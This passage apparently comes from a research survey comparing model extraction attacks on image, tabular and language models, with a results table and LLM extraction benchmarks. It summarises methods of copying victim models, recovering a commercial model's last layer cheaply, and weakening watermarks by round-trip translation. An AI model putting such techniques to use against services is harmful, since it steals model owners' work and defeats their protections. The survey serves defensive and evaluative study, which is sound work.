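Most papers measure fidelity on the victim's test set, which consists of ordinary inputs. Two models can agree on these and still disagree on unusual ones. Jagielski and colleagues repeatedly trained a clothing classifier on the same data. The resulting models agreed on 93.4% of test images, but on only 67.1% of adversarial images and 60.2% of random noise images.

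A decision tree may have a branch that no test record reaches, and a copy could omit that branch and still score 100% on the test records. Khouna and colleagues copied trees using counterfactual explanations, which show a customer a similar input that would have received a different answer. They measured fidelity on points drawn evenly from the whole input space as well as on test records. Oksuz and colleagues prefer this approach when someone claims to have recovered a model's full behaviour.

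Tests with adversarial examples could probe the victim's decision boundary, but researchers run them differently. Oliynyk and colleagues collected 12 papers that measured how often images designed to fool the copy also fooled the victim. The largest change allowed to an input value ranged from 0.01 in one paper to 0.9 in another. Larger changes fool models more easily, so the percentages aren't comparable.

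Fidelity needs a different definition when a model writes text, because two good answers rarely match word for word. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) recommends comparing the models' perplexities, which measure how well a model predicts a text. Other researchers score the similarity of the answers. But answers can be similar in style even when the models differ greatly in ability. Oliynyk and colleagues describe a study by Gudibande and colleagues, which found that open models trained to imitate ChatGPT picked up its style but were much less factual.

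### Rules for a fair comparison

Oksuz and colleagues recommend plotting fidelity against the number of queries, which would show the gap at any number of queries. They also recommend comparing how many queries each attack needs to reach the same fidelity. They want studies to report the size and precision of each reply and, where possible, how often the server ran the model. Above all, they want each study to include a baseline attack without explanations, which the formula for $\Delta$ requires.

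Oliynyk and colleagues ask researchers to report the copy's accuracy and fidelity, along with the victim's accuracy. They also ask them to count any of the victim's answers used to tune the copy towards the query budget, leave standard test sets intact, and test the attack with each component removed in turn. MExMI's experiments only partly meet this last request, because they don't include a version with semi-supervised training but no membership inference.

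### The main studies side by side

The table applies the formula as far as the published results allow. It lists each result first without the signal and then with it, as accuracy in per cent unless marked otherwise. The MExMI rows use k-center selection, its strongest baseline.

| Study | Modality and victim | Extra signal | Budget | Result | Does the comparison isolate the signal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
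| *MExMI* | Image: CIFAR-10 classifier | Membership scores | 16,000 queries | Fidelity 86.26 → 94.06 | No: training method also changes, and non-members are a different kind of image |
| *MExMI* | Text: AG's News classifier | Membership scores | 30,000 queries | Fidelity 85.03 → 88.49 | No, for similar reasons |
| Milli and colleagues | Image: small MNIST network | Input gradients | Set by a 95% accuracy target | 1,000 → 10 queries | Yes, though each gradient reply is much larger |
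| *MEGEX* | Image: CIFAR-10 classifier | Input gradients | 20 million queries | 81.13 → 91.61 | Mostly, but with a weak baseline |
| Yan and colleagues (DTMEA) | Image: CIFAR-10 classifier | Explanations | – | Gain of up to 9.25 points | Yes, for the best of four explanation methods |
| Li and colleagues | Image: VGG-11, eight layers hidden | Gradients from split training | 1,000 training images, up to 100,000 gradients | 70.28 → 71.32 | Yes |
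| Li and colleagues | Image: the same VGG-11 | Three known layers | 1,000 training images | 49.64 → 70.28 | Only against untrained layers |
| Zhang and colleagues | Image: ResNet-18, last layer hidden | All other weights | Under one query per 100 training images | 19.88 → 87.55 | Yes, but with a weak baseline |
| Rakin and colleagues | Image: ResNet-18 | Leaked bits | 4,096 labelled images, no queries | 72.68 → 89.15 | Yes |
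| Raj and Varma | Image: ResNet-18 | Stronger public base for the copy | 5,000 queries | Fidelity 64.53 → 77.12 | No: architecture also changes |
| Krishna and colleagues | Text: BERT-large on SQuAD | Public pretrained base | 87,599 queries | F1 58.9 → 86.1 | No: architecture also changes |
| Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues | Text: six BERT-like models | Equations for the last layer | A tenth of the training set's size | Fidelity up 0.7 points on average | No: both attackers know the base |
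| Zhou and colleagues | Text and image: up to 1.5 billion parameters | Disguised weights | Labelled data, at most 1% of the training set's size | 62.5 → about 90 | Yes, in single runs |
| Carlini and colleagues (2024) | Text: OpenAI's ada and babbage | Token scores and biases | $4 and $12 | Last layer, almost exact | No copy to compare |

No two rows from different studies share the same victim model, data and budget, so the size of the gains is not a fair way to rank the signals. Among the CIFAR-10 classifiers alone, the number of queries ranges from zero to 20 million. Zhang and colleagues' 68-point gain is the largest partly because their attacker without weights did so badly.

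Gains in points can also mislead when the baselines differ. MExMI gained 7.8 points on photographs, which removed 57% of the disagreements between copy and victim, and 3.5 points on news articles, which removed 23%. Jagielski and colleagues gained 1.5 points from gradient matching, but this removed 30% of the disagreements, a larger share than MExMI removed on news articles.

The image studies in the table mostly attack small classifiers, as does the wider literature. CIFAR-10 appears in 38 of the 47 papers that Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed, MNIST in 21 and SVHN in 15. All but two of the papers used at least one of CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

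The text studies either copy BERT-sized classifiers and report accuracy or agreement, or recover the last layer of a commercial model and report the cost in dollars. These results can't be compared without knowing how much a recovered last layer helps someone train a copy, which nobody has measured. Zhou and colleagues' experiment is the main exception in model size, but its attacker had disguised weights taken from a device, so it doesn't show what a customer of an online service could do.

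### Benchmarks that run several attacks

In 2022, *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* called for a unified way of testing attacks and noted that many papers did not report the number of queries or the complexity of the victim model. Researchers have since built parts of such a test.

For images, *Attackers Can Do Better* tests combinations of three victim models, five budgets from 1,000 to 45,000 queries, three data sources and several ways of choosing queries. Copies trained on one of those sources, a set of images made with Stable Diffusion, performed about as well as earlier data-free copies that had used roughly a hundred times as many queries. Every attacker received only hard labels, so the results don't measure what scores or gradients would add.

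*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports six attacks on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open language model with 70 billion parameters. Each attacker made 1,000 queries and trained a copy starting from the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers measured the copies' average accuracy on six sets of questions and how similar their answers were to the original model's.

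The ranking of the copying methods depended on the measure. Ordinary training on the victim's answers gave 61.10% accuracy and a similarity score of 0.337. Model Leeching, which trains the copy only on the extracted final answers, gave nearly the same accuracy (61.05%) but a similarity of 0.073. QEDKS, which asks follow-up questions, had the highest similarity (0.349) and 59.10% accuracy. GAD, which trains a second network to distinguish the copy's answers from the victim's, had the lowest average accuracy (55.80%) but the highest score on school mathematics problems (86.05%).

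More queries didn't reliably improve the copies. Liu and colleagues tested four of the attacks with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries. At the largest budget, Model Leeching's accuracy fell sharply, and two other attacks produced copies whose answers were more repetitive and less like the victim's. The researchers didn't tune the configuration of the trainable weights for each budget, so the decline may be due more to the training settings than to the extra data. A curve of fidelity against queries would have the same weakness unless researchers tuned the attack for each query budget.

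Their main comparison also lacks the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before any attack. That model could already follow instructions and answer questions, so without its score readers can compare the attacks with each other but can't tell how much any of them added.

Defences also gave inconsistent results. Altering the victim's answers to make them less useful for training harmed the QEDKS copy but had little effect on ordinary training. Two query detectors recognised QEDKS's generated questions but could hardly tell questions taken from existing datasets apart from normal traffic. An attacker could weaken one watermark by translating the answers into French and back before training, but this cut the copy's accuracy from 58.05% to 48.62%.

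Liu and colleagues also describe DistillGuard (2026), which compares defences using one fixed pair of models, and a position paper by Kurmanji and colleagues (2026), which proposes a broader benchmark without running it. Attackers in Liu and colleagues' own benchmark see only text, with no token probabilities, gradients or weights, so it can't measure how much other kinds of access would help them. Oksuz and colleagues propose the kind of benchmark that would fill this gap, which would keep the task and the attacker's other knowledge fixed and vary only whether the service returns labels, scores or some type of explanation.

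### Untested combinations

None of the 13 extraction studies in Oksuz and colleagues' review used text. Seven used tabular data, five used images and one used graphs. The tabular results can be strong. Aïvodji and colleagues used counterfactual explanations to copy a model trained on census records with about 93% fidelity from 1,000 queries. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the decision, such as a higher income, but a text classifier has no equally simple list of values to vary.

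Even image research has large gaps. Oliynyk and colleagues sorted the 47 papers into 24 combinations of the attacker's data, the victim's output and whether the two models share an architecture. A quarter of the combinations had no papers. No paper gave explanations or gradients to an attacker whose real images came from a different source than the victim's, which is probably the most common situation in practice. Li and colleagues' gradient matching with CIFAR-100 images comes closest, but it attacks a training protocol rather than a finished service.

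Also, no one appears to have published a test of returned gradients against a victim trained on ImageNet or a larger dataset. MExMI's victims classified small images and news articles, so the evidence for choosing queries by membership is no broader. Researchers have attacked larger victims without using either signal. Jagielski and colleagues copied a classifier with 193 million parameters that had been trained on a billion Instagram photographs. They sent it about 130,000 ImageNet photographs and trained the copy on the scores it returned.

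That experiment included a control, a model of the same design trained on the same photographs with ImageNet's own labels. The correct class was among the control's five most likely answers for 83.50% of test images, and among the copy's for 84.81%. Training on the victim's answers instead of the public labels therefore raised accuracy by 1.3 points. The gain was 0.6 points when the attacker used all 1.3 million ImageNet photographs.

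Existing results don't settle whether gradients would add much in such a case. Estimating the gradient for one photograph of this size takes over 150,000 ordinary queries, so an attacker could hardly obtain gradients unless the service returned them. But Milli and colleagues measured much smaller savings for deep networks than for shallow ones. A direct test looks feasible, since a public ImageNet classifier could serve as the victim and storing one gradient for each of 130,000 photographs would take about 78 gigabytes at 32-bit precision.
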